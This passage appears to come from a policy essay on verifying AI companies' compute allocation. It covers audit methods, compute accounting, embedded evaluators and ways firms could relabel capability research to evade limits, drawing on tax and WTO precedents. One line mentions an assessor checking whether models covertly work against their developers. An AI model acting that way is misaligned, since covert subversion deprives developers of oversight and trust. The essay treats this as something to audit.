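Reinforcement learning weakens all these signals because most of its time is spent generating rollouts, which is inference. If a developer generates the rollouts on one set of chips and updates the weights on another, a sensor on the generating chips will correctly report inference, even though the work counts as capability research under a destination test. The weights on those chips change only when a new version arrives. The rhythm in the power supply would probably be slower and less regular, since each update must wait for long rollouts to finish.

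Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, tested fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Running research agents and generating synthetic data are even harder to identify because neither changes a model's weights. Even a perfect detector of training would put them in the same category as customer service.

### Re-running samples of a declared job

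An auditor can check a job directly by repeating part of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. While the job runs, the company saves its code, data, random settings and intermediate results, and gives the auditor a hash of each so that it can't change them later.
2. When the job has finished, the auditor picks some parts at random.
3. A secure computer, which both sides trust, repeats the calculation for those parts.
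4. The auditor compares the results with the hashes.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning and inference. The system records the data passing between blocks of the model's layers, and a protected processor recalculates only the blocks the checker selects. For inference, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes re-running the model with the same random seed and comparing the result with the original answer token by token. Because the answer already exists, the model can check every token in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again.

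Random selection keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of a company's records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand. If the company misreports one in a hundred, about 300 checks are enough. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are. If a company divides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into a million equal parts, repeating 3,200 of them takes 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 50 H800 chips for a month at 25 per cent utilisation.

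Re-running shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but it doesn't rule out that the chips also did other work. It can also help with classification, because a program on the secure computer could search the sampled training data for customers' conversations that the company had promised not to use.

The method isn't ready for large-scale use. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so auditors have to accept small differences without letting false records through. Baker and colleagues say work also remains on the secure clusters and on tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

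### Making the chip-hours add up

Compute accounting checks for undeclared use. An auditor counts the known chips, calculates the most computation they could have done in a period, and subtracts the work that other checks have confirmed. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden job, the company can't have run one on those chips.

For example, 10,000 H800 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the company declares jobs that used 7 million of them, it could have used the other 200,000 to perform about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 25 per cent utilisation. A run of that size is well below the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the MIRI treaty's ban, but large enough that the treaty would require a report.

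It is harder to check that the declared jobs needed all the hours assigned to them. A job that takes 5 million chip-hours at 25 per cent utilisation would take about 3.6 million at 35 per cent. Unless the auditor knows which utilisation the company achieved, another 1.4 million hours are in doubt, seven times the visible gap. Baker and colleagues regard estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

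Power meters could help, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared compute a perfect reading of total energy would still leave possible. Leaving aside energy used for things like cooling, the limit as a fraction of the machine's capacity is

h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the fraction of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each of its operations might plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least that an undeclared operation might take. If declared work uses half the capacity at 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, and undeclared work could take as little as 0.8, the reading can't rule out undeclared work equal to a quarter of capacity. The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

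Using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case limit on undeclared compute of 1.16 times capacity, so a power reading alone might not rule out any amount of it. The figure can exceed 1 because chips process some number formats faster than the declared one. The limit fell to 0.059 when the auditor could re-run the declared work under observed conditions and impose other restrictions. Even this best case is too loose for the strictest proposals, because 5.9 per cent of capacity is more than the 5 per cent that the AI Futures Project's example floors would leave for capability research. Energy readings are much better suited to enforcing a rule against very large secret runs.

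All this applies only to chips the auditor knows about. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each building and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. For a single company, the auditor can also check the total against purchase records and cloud bills.

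### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The devices hash all the data that passes through and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the company keeps the data. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared computation to check whether it produces the data that left the cluster.

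The design uses optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so each side can see what the other's equipment sends. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The devices also standardise the timing and technical details of network messages, because these could otherwise carry hidden information.

This method detects the results of undeclared work when they leave the cluster, but not the work itself. If a company secretly trained a better model inside the cluster and used it to serve customers, its answers wouldn't match the ones the auditor got by rerunning the same requests on the declared model. Inspectors still have to make sure that the cluster has no other outside connection, and the company has to store all the recorded data for as long as the rule requires.

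The June 2026 proposal is a design, not a working product. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They designed it for customer traffic, which follows a fairly uniform pattern. A research cluster, where staff and agents constantly send in new code, would probably be harder to check. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to decide which workloads to permit.

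### Hardware restricted to inference

A regulator could make training impractical on some chips instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on connections between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link can carry text but is too slow for the data that chips exchange during training.

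Training sends far more data through the link than serving customers does. If a model has 300 billion parameters and each training step sends two bytes per parameter, each step sends 600 gigabytes, which would take an hour and forty minutes at 100 megabytes a second. A group serving customers might produce 100,000 tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can travel with about 200 bytes of packaging, so the group would need only about 20 megabytes a second.

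Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But training methods that require less communication would weaken the limit. The 128 chips could also perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year on their own if they were H800s running at 25 per cent utilisation. The greater weakness for a rule about capability research is that hardware restricted to inference can still run research agents and generate synthetic data. The slow link would delay reinforcement learning somewhat, because each new version of the weights has to reach the chips that generate rollouts.

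Scher and Thiergart also mention chips built only for inference, which they say developers would need to start work on early. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more flexible approach in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could confirm what the chip was running or block work that broke a rule. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

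A simpler step is to prove which model produced an answer. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the program running inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this proof as achievable in the near term and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if it were required. The paper finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. The signed statement would identify the model but not the reason for the request.

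### Cloud providers and whistleblowers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute, so their cloud providers already know how many chips they use and when. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues that describes providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". A provider can also trust chip readings more than an outside inspector can, because the developer renting the chips doesn't control the underlying system.

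Providers could therefore supply an independent total almost immediately. A regulator would need figures from all of a company's providers, and the method wouldn't work for Google or Meta, which own their chips. Providers also have little reason to accuse one of their largest customers, and they usually can't tell whether an experiment is meant for safety or capability.

Employees can often tell whether compute was used as declared. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 30 people know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. With five people, it is about 23 per cent. These figures are only a guide because real employees influence one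 another, but a false classification is riskier for the company if it needs many people's cooperation. Interviews can also reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts and the records.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct way to check a job's class is to have an auditor who works inside the company read the project's plan, examine its code and ask the people who ran it what they were trying to find out. In September 2026, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify commitments to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

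Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

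METR's stated task is to assess risks, and the terms that NDTV describes don't include checking how Anthropic divides its chips, so the arrangement isn't an audit of compute. METR may be able to see some of the figures, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't publish, and presents giving evaluators access as the alternative to publishing. The ban on seeing customer data would make it harder to confirm that Anthropic doesn't train on customers' conversations.

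OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive source code, training data and saved copies of models, and may talk with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
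| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training |
| Goodfire | Analysing and debugging models during training |

None of these tasks covers compute allocation either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. A compute rule needs continuous checks, because a company can change how it uses its chips from day to day. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Still, an auditor of classifications would need much the same code, data and interviews, so extending the agreements would be easier than starting from nothing.

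In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do this job because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it has too few employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The objections about independence and authority are strong, and a law could meet them by setting rules on conflicts of interest and giving auditors a right of access.

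Auditors need fewer staff if they examine a random sample of jobs. Suppose a company runs 2,000 safety jobs a week and each takes an hour to examine. Six auditors working 40 hours a week could examine 240. If 1 per cent of the jobs were in the wrong class, the auditors would have about a 91 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. They would still have to recognise it, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether an experiment was mainly for safety.

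### Domestic enforcement and rival states

A government enforcing a rule against domestic companies does not need much of this technology. If the law lets it, it can require records, compare them with cloud providers' figures, question employees under oath and punish false statements. A company might hide a few experiments, but it would have trouble building a secret data centre or manufacturing altered chips. Auditors inside the companies, cloud providers' records and protection for whistleblowers would be a reasonable start.

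Rival governments need much stronger evidence, because each has to assume that the other could direct its companies to falsify records, interfere with equipment and silence employees. Scher and Thiergart reviewed methods for this situation and found that most needed years of development, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research on them has advanced considerably. Intelligence agencies can add evidence, but it may be hard to share.

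Rivals have the most difficulty verifying compliance when a rule depends on the purpose of the compute, because proving purpose requires disclosing the work. Hashes and sealed processors can confirm how much compute a company used without revealing its methods. For example, Petrie and colleagues describe certifying that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. Nobody can yet do the same for the claim that an experiment was mainly about safety. Someone has to read the plan and understand the work, and may learn from it how to build a better model.

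The redactions in METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic show that this is already a problem within one country. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

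A domestic regulator can manage this conflict by letting auditors see everything and publishing only the total for each class, the margin of error and any disputes. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their research plans, and exchanging their best methods would itself speed up progress. An international agreement will therefore probably have to rely on quantities that equipment can check, such as the number of chips or the size of a training run, and leave finer distinctions between safety and capability research to each country.

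## Finding and preventing relabelling

Even after an auditor confirms how many chip-hours a company used, some of them may be in the wrong class. Relabelling means declaring a use under a less restricted class without changing the use itself. A company may lie, for example by recording a week of rollouts as customer service. It may also resolve a doubtful case in its own favour, for example by listing work on a reward model as safety research when the team also hopes to improve the product.

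A company can also reorganise its work so that the declaration it wants to make is true. For example, it can honestly report less research if it closes its data-generation team and pays a supplier to do the same job on the supplier's chips.

Penalties deter false declarations, but if they also apply to honest mistakes, companies will hide their doubts from auditors. For doubtful cases, a regulator can rule in advance, keeping the job in the more restricted class until it decides, and publish its reasoning without the company's secrets. Neither measure helps when a company reorganises its work, because the company has declared nothing false, so the regulator has to change what the rule counts.

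### From 5 to 12 per cent

Suppose a company declares the AI Futures Project's example shares, with 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers, 25 per cent for safety research and 5 per cent for capability research. If a tenth of the inference class is really capability research, the true share is

5 + 0.1 × 70 = 12 per cent

That is 2.4 times the limit, although 93 per cent of the company's compute is labelled correctly. In general, if a fraction e of a class of size s is really research, and the research limit is r, the company does 1 + es/r times as much research as the rule allows. The table compares the 5 per cent limit with a looser rule that allows 30 per cent for research and has no safety class.

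| Part of the inference class that is really research | Research under a 5% limit | Research under a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 times the limit | 1.02 times |
| 5% | 1.7 times | 1.12 times |
| 10% | 2.4 times | 1.23 times |

If methods improve in proportion to the square root of experiment compute, which is one plausible assumption, 2.4 times as much experiment compute would make them improve about 55 per cent faster. Capability wouldn't grow 2.4 times as fast, but this is still a large effect for a mistake in one job out of ten.

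A strict limit therefore requires very accurate labels in the large classes. To keep the excess below a tenth of the 5 per cent limit, the error in the inference class must stay below about 0.7 per cent. At that error rate, if jobs are of equal size, an auditor needs to check about 440 random jobs for a 96 per cent chance that the sample includes a misdeclared one. If a tenth of the jobs were misdeclared, 30 checks would give the same chance.

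### Six ways to move research out of its class

| Method | Sign an auditor could look for | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring research as inference | More chip-hours than customers' usage can explain | Unexplained compute counts as research, with a backstop cap on single runs |
| Declaring research as safety work | Code from safety projects that soon turns up in the training of new models | Compulsory publication |
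| Moving work to a partner | A supplier with a lot of compute and hardly any other customers | Compute used on a company's behalf counts as its own |
| Splitting the company | Separate firms that share owners, staff, weights or unpublished methods | One limit for all related firms |
| Dividing a training run | Training that starts from weights of unexplained origin | All training behind a set of weights counts together |
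| Generating data before the limit starts | Inference that rises before the start date while sales don't | The compute behind stored data counts when the company trains on it |

Companies are most tempted to hide research in the inference class, because it is the largest class and the rule encourages them to fill it. Auditors can check the declared inference hours against evidence from outside the company. Suppose a company declares 70 million chip-hours spent serving customers, and customers' bills show 63 trillion tokens. If one chip produces a million tokens an hour, that accounts for 63 million chip-hours. The other 7 million might have served free users or stood idle, but under a default rule they count as research until the company documents them.

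The test depends on an up-to-date measurement of the chips' speed. If engineers make serving 10 per cent faster and the company keeps declaring the old speed, it can use about 9 per cent of the inference class for research without leaving a gap. The backstop cap helps if the company hides one very large run, but it doesn't catch thousands of small experiments.

Calero would state the limit in FLOP partly because spending and chip-hours are easier to game. If the limit were in dollars, for example, a cloud provider could charge a developer less for research chips and more for inference chips without changing the total bill.

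A safety floor creates a different incentive, because the company has to use those chips for something and would like to gain from it. Having to publish the results reduces that gain. For its separate rule on which models may do AI research, the AI Futures Project suggests that the company allow safety work only on compute whose results it must publish. Nobody could then describe a private capability experiment as safety research. This restriction would also stop genuine safety work that is too dangerous to publish, so it would need the same exceptions as the publication rule.

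### Partners and related companies

If the rule counts only the compute that a developer owns or rents, the developer has an incentive to move work to a partner. A ban on obtaining AI-generated data covers partners that supply such data, and counting money spent on other companies' models covers paid use of those models. Neither covers a partner that runs experiments and sends back only advice, so the rule has to include any compute that someone uses on the developer's behalf.

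In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined how compute suppliers could help enforce AI rules. They warn that a supplier with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny in such cases and, in the longer term, rules to keep suppliers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also propose investigating who ultimately owns or controls a high-risk customer, as banks do. This would help expose a supplier that a developer had set up to collude in false reports.

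Developers can also move work abroad. Heim and colleagues expect that if one country acts alone, some developers and suppliers will move to places with weaker oversight. They discuss exporting advanced chips only to countries with similar rules as one remedy, but note that this could hurt American chip companies. A country can at least count the foreign compute its own developers rent.

A fixed cap for each company gives companies a reason to split, and so does a tax that begins above a certain amount. With an annual cap of 100 units of research compute and a tax on everything above 40, a company that uses 90 units pays tax on 50 of them. If it splits into three firms that use 30 units each, none of them pays the tax, and their combined cap is 300 units. Calero says that a regulator would have to prevent splitting or add up the compute of related entities, but he doesn't define "related".

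Ownership alone would be a poor test of whether two firms count as one. It could combine a developer with a cloud company that had only invested in it, yet miss two developers that have different owners but agree to share every result. Shared weights, code and unpublished methods are better evidence that two firms are doing research as one. Calero also raises the possibility of capping the whole field, since ideas spread between companies anyway. Splitting a company wouldn't increase the total under such a cap, but the government would have to decide how to divide the total among companies.

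### Divided runs and early starts

Heim and colleagues expect some developers to avoid being reported by doing part of a training run with one cloud provider and continuing with another. Criminals do something similar, called structuring, when they break a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. At 25 per cent utilisation, about 52,000 H800 chips perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A developer that rents that many chips from three providers in turn, for a month each, performs only about a third of 10²⁶ FLOP with each, but every provider can see that the customer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at that rate.

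If the developer uses all three at once, each provider sees only a third of the rate, so the providers would have to compare records. Heim and colleagues think they could do this without revealing much about their customers, but mention possible antitrust problems. They also argue that a threshold slightly above current models is hard to evade. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so the developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply so many chips. This argument doesn't apply to a low limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP. About 520 H800s reach that in 90 days, and many providers could supply part of that compute.

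A rule can remove most of the benefit of relabelling by adding the compute used to train a saved model to the total for any training that starts from it, whichever company supplied the chips. California's law already adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to the original run's total.

A company can get around a limit without making any false statement by generating training data before the limit starts, which the AI Futures Project worries about in the case of a pause. If a company uses 20 per cent of its chips to generate synthetic data for the three months before a rule begins, it uses as much compute as a 5 per cent research class would allow in the whole first year, assuming its fleet stays the same size. To prevent this, a regulator could have companies list their stored data on the first day and file hashes of it. A company that later trained on that data would have to count the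 compute used to generate it towards its limit. Records for older data may be poor, but the regulator could roughly estimate the compute from the number of tokens and the size of the model that generated them.

### How large a penalty has to be

Disguising a workload usually makes it less efficient, and Heim and colleagues advise regulators to weigh that cost, together with the penalties, against what a company gains by evading the rule. If G is the gain from relabelling, c the cost of the disguise, q the chance of detection and P the penalty, relabelling pays when

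G > c + qP

If a company would gain $500 million by relabelling, would spend $100 million on the disguise and has a 40 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter it. The gain is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because a company may value a lead over its rivals far above any cost it can measure.

A regulator could take the penalty in compute, which would avoid having to estimate how much money the hidden research compute was worth to the company. For every chip-hour of research that a company misdeclared, it might lose three from its next research allowance. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, it would expect to lose 1.2 chip-hours for each one it hid. A company that thinks the next few months will decide the race might still accept a later loss in exchange for more research now, so the deduction should take effect quickly.

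The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, with interviews and whistleblower protection, might be enough to verify a company's compute shares, though it would prefer to have auditors too. But penalties depend on a clear rule, because a court is unlikely to impose a billion-dollar fine over a borderline experiment.

### Chinese firms that relabelled ordinary costs

Nobody has yet enforced a limit on AI research compute, but governments have long given tax relief for research, which gives companies an incentive to count other spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much companies did this under a programme called InnoCom. A firm qualified for a 15 per cent tax rate if, among other conditions, its research spending exceeded a set share of its sales. After a 2008 reform, the normal tax rate was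 25 per cent, and the research spending threshold was 6 per cent of sales for small firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized firms and 3 per cent for large firms.

The study used tax records for 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms each year. Many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size, but they did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms provided a further check. Before 2008 they already paid low taxes and showed no clustering, but after losing that privilege they began to cluster at 3 per cent.

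Some of this was real research. To estimate how much was relabelled, Chen and colleagues looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, next to items such as office equipment and business travel, so if a firm moves travel costs into research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. At the threshold, these other expenses dropped by 0.8 per cent of sales for large firms, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report. They dropped by 1.3 per cent of sales for medium-sized firms and 1.4 per cent for small firms.

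Firms that choose to join the programme differ from those that don't, so the drop alone doesn't measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides how much to invest and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data for large firms. They estimated that relabelled costs made up 24.2 per cent of reported research spending on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan had to report 30 million yuan of research spending to qualify, and at the average share about 7 million of that was relabelled.

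Part of the drop may have causes other than relabelling, since a firm might shift resources into research or start recording research costs it had previously overlooked. Assuming that a quarter of the drop had such causes made relabelling appear somewhat more costly for firms but barely changed the other estimates.

In the model, small overstatements cost firms little, but the cost rises quickly with the size of the overstatement. This suggests that a 5 per cent research limit would be easy to evade, because a company can greatly exceed it by mislabelling a small fraction of a much larger class. Stronger incentives also increased relabelling. In a simulation with a 6 per cent threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

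The Chinese firms exaggerated their research, whereas AI companies under a limit would understate theirs, so the 24.2 per cent figure is not a forecast for AI companies. If the same fraction of a 25 per cent safety class were really capability research, it would add 6 percentage points to the 5 that the rule allowed. The way the firms cheated is more informative than the amount. Tax authorities had invoices from both sides of each transaction, which made it hard to invent expenses, so firms moved real expenses between categories. Cloud providers' records would similarly make it hard for an AI company to hide chips, so it would instead mislabel what the chips were used for.

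Auditors could copy the method by checking whether a company's research share repeatedly ends up just below the limit while a neighbouring class grows without explanation. They would have only a handful of companies to compare instead of hundreds of thousands, so they would need to follow each one over many months, but they could also examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues found that concentrating audits on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly, and that this can make a sharp threshold work better than a tax credit open to everyone.

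### Box shifting

Farm subsidies show what can happen when a rule limits one class and leaves another unlimited. WTO rules limit the trade-distorting support in the amber box but put no limit on the green box. Banga (2016), in *Impact of Green Box Subsidies on Agricultural Productivity, Production and International Trade*, traced the resulting "box-shifting":

| | Amber box, 1995 | Amber box, 2010 | Green box, 1995 | Green box, 2010 |
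|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €50.1 billion | €6.5 billion | €9.2 billion | €68 billion |
| United States | $6.2 billion | $4.1 billion | $46 billion | $120 billion |

The European figures fit the description well, because green support grew by somewhat more than amber support fell. The American figures don't, because amber support fell by only about $2 billion while green support rose by $74 billion. The green box also includes food aid for poor households, which accounted for most farm bill spending in 2010. Japan reduced its spending in both boxes.

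In Europe, most of this shift changed the support itself as well as its label. The EU replaced support for prices with payments that didn't depend on current production, and such payments rose from 1 per cent of its green-box spending to about half. The rules encouraged this, and Banga accepts that moving support between boxes is legitimate if the new payments have minimal effects on production and trade. She doubts that they do. Farmers had to keep their land fit for production to receive the European payments, and the money can help them get credit.

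Banga estimates that green-box subsidies raised farm productivity by about 60 per cent in the EU and 51 per cent in the United States between 1995 and 2007. These figures seem too large to take literally, and the green box includes research and training, which are supposed to raise productivity. Still, the estimates are a reason to check the effects of an exempt class instead of assuming they are small.

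An AI company could close a capability project and start a safety project that yields some of the same gains. An auditor should check what changed apart from the name. If the same people run the same code on the same model, the company has relabelled the work. If the experiments are new, the change may be what the regulator wanted, and the auditor should then estimate how much the safety project still contributes to capabilities.

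### The cotton dispute

Brazil challenged American support for cotton growers at the WTO, including two programmes that the United States defended as green-box support. The first ran from 1996 to 2002 and the second replaced it. Both paid farmers according to how much cotton they had grown in an earlier base period, even if they now grew something else or nothing at all. But farmers who planted fruit or most vegetables on that land lost some or all of the payment, and the second programme extended this rule to wild rice.

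One green-box criterion requires that the amount of a payment not be "related to" the type of crop grown after the base period. The United States argued that this forbids only payments for growing something, and that its condition just discouraged certain crops. In March 2005 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, rejected the argument because reducing a farmer's payment for planting vegetables pushes production towards the crops that remain eligible. Farmers were free to plant nothing, but the overwhelming majority went on growing permitted crops. The ruling suggests that the payments might have qualified if they had required farmers to grow nothing at all.

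Both programmes lost their green-box status because of one condition, even though most of their design met the criteria. An AI rule could work the same way. Suppose a developer's contract looks mostly like ordinary customer service, but it gives a discount on inference to customers who send back corrected outputs for training the next model. Under a strict reading, all the compute sold on those terms would leave the external class. The developer could avoid this by removing the condition.

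The second programme had also let some farmers choose a newer base period, and Brazil objected that a base period should be fixed. The WTO Appellate Body declined to rule on this because the payments had already failed on other grounds. AI regulators would face the same question if they set each company's cap as a percentage of its past research compute. Companies that expected an update would do more research beforehand to earn a larger cap. A base period that ended before anyone proposed the rule would prevent this, as long as the government never moved it.

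The WTO's procedure is a poor model for AI. The final ruling came nine years after the first programme began, when that programme had already expired. An AI company might have trained several generations of models before losing such a case. A regulator needs to make provisional decisions within days and count the disputed compute as research in the meantime. The WTO also relied on a rival to complain. Brazil could read American farm law, but AI developers can't see how their competitors label jobs unless the rule makes those competitors publish the labels.

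### Narrow classes or broad ones

Narrow classes suit pacing better because they let a regulator restrict experiments that improve frontier models without also restricting a protein model, a security test or a legal department's assistant. But a company can gain by choosing the more favourable label wherever two classes border each other, and the number of borders rises from one with two classes to as many as 21 with seven.

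The boundary between two categories matters only if the rule treats them differently. Companies can therefore report their compute in many categories, which gives the regulator useful information, while the limit applies to only two or three of them.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit capability research to 5 per cent of a company's compute, and the company needs another 3 per cent for office work. If office work is exempt, the company can declare research as office work and exceed 5 per cent by any amount it can hide. If the regulator instead caps all internal use at 8 per cent, the company might cut its office work and use the whole 8 per cent for research. That is more research than the regulator wanted, but the maximum is known and the company gains nothing by mislabelling it.

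IISD's *What National Farm Policy Trends Could Mean for Efforts to Update WTO* (2020) recommends a similar simplification for farm support. It proposes an overall limit on trade-distorting support, set as a percentage of the value of production, and much stronger reporting requirements. Such a limit removes the benefit of moving money between kinds of distorting support. A government could still move money into a class that has no limit, so the line between limited and unlimited classes still needs careful checking.

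A few broad classes also require less judgement than many narrow ones, so officials have fewer decisions they could use to favour one company or punish another. The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning when comparing compute shares with estimates of risk. A company might bribe the government to overlook a violation of a compute rule, but outsiders could prove the violation more easily than they could prove an assessor was biased.

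Restricting a whole class of compute use also limits the useful work within it. A company allowed to spend 8 per cent of its compute on all internal use will probably drop a protein model before it drops research that improves its main product. An exemption is worth adding another category boundary if evidence can settle most cases without judging the company's intentions. Service to paying customers meets that condition fairly well, because customers have their own records. A model trained only on protein data also meets it, because an auditor can inspect the data, but private safety research does not.

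The simplest version would only distinguish compute used for outside customers from everything else. The AI Futures Project says a floor for external inference would be enough by itself to pace the frontier, and treats a 90 per cent floor as roughly equivalent to its combination of 70 and 25 per cent. Auditors would no longer have to separate safety research from capability research. But both would have to share the same 10 per cent of the company's chips, and the company would decide how much safety research to do.
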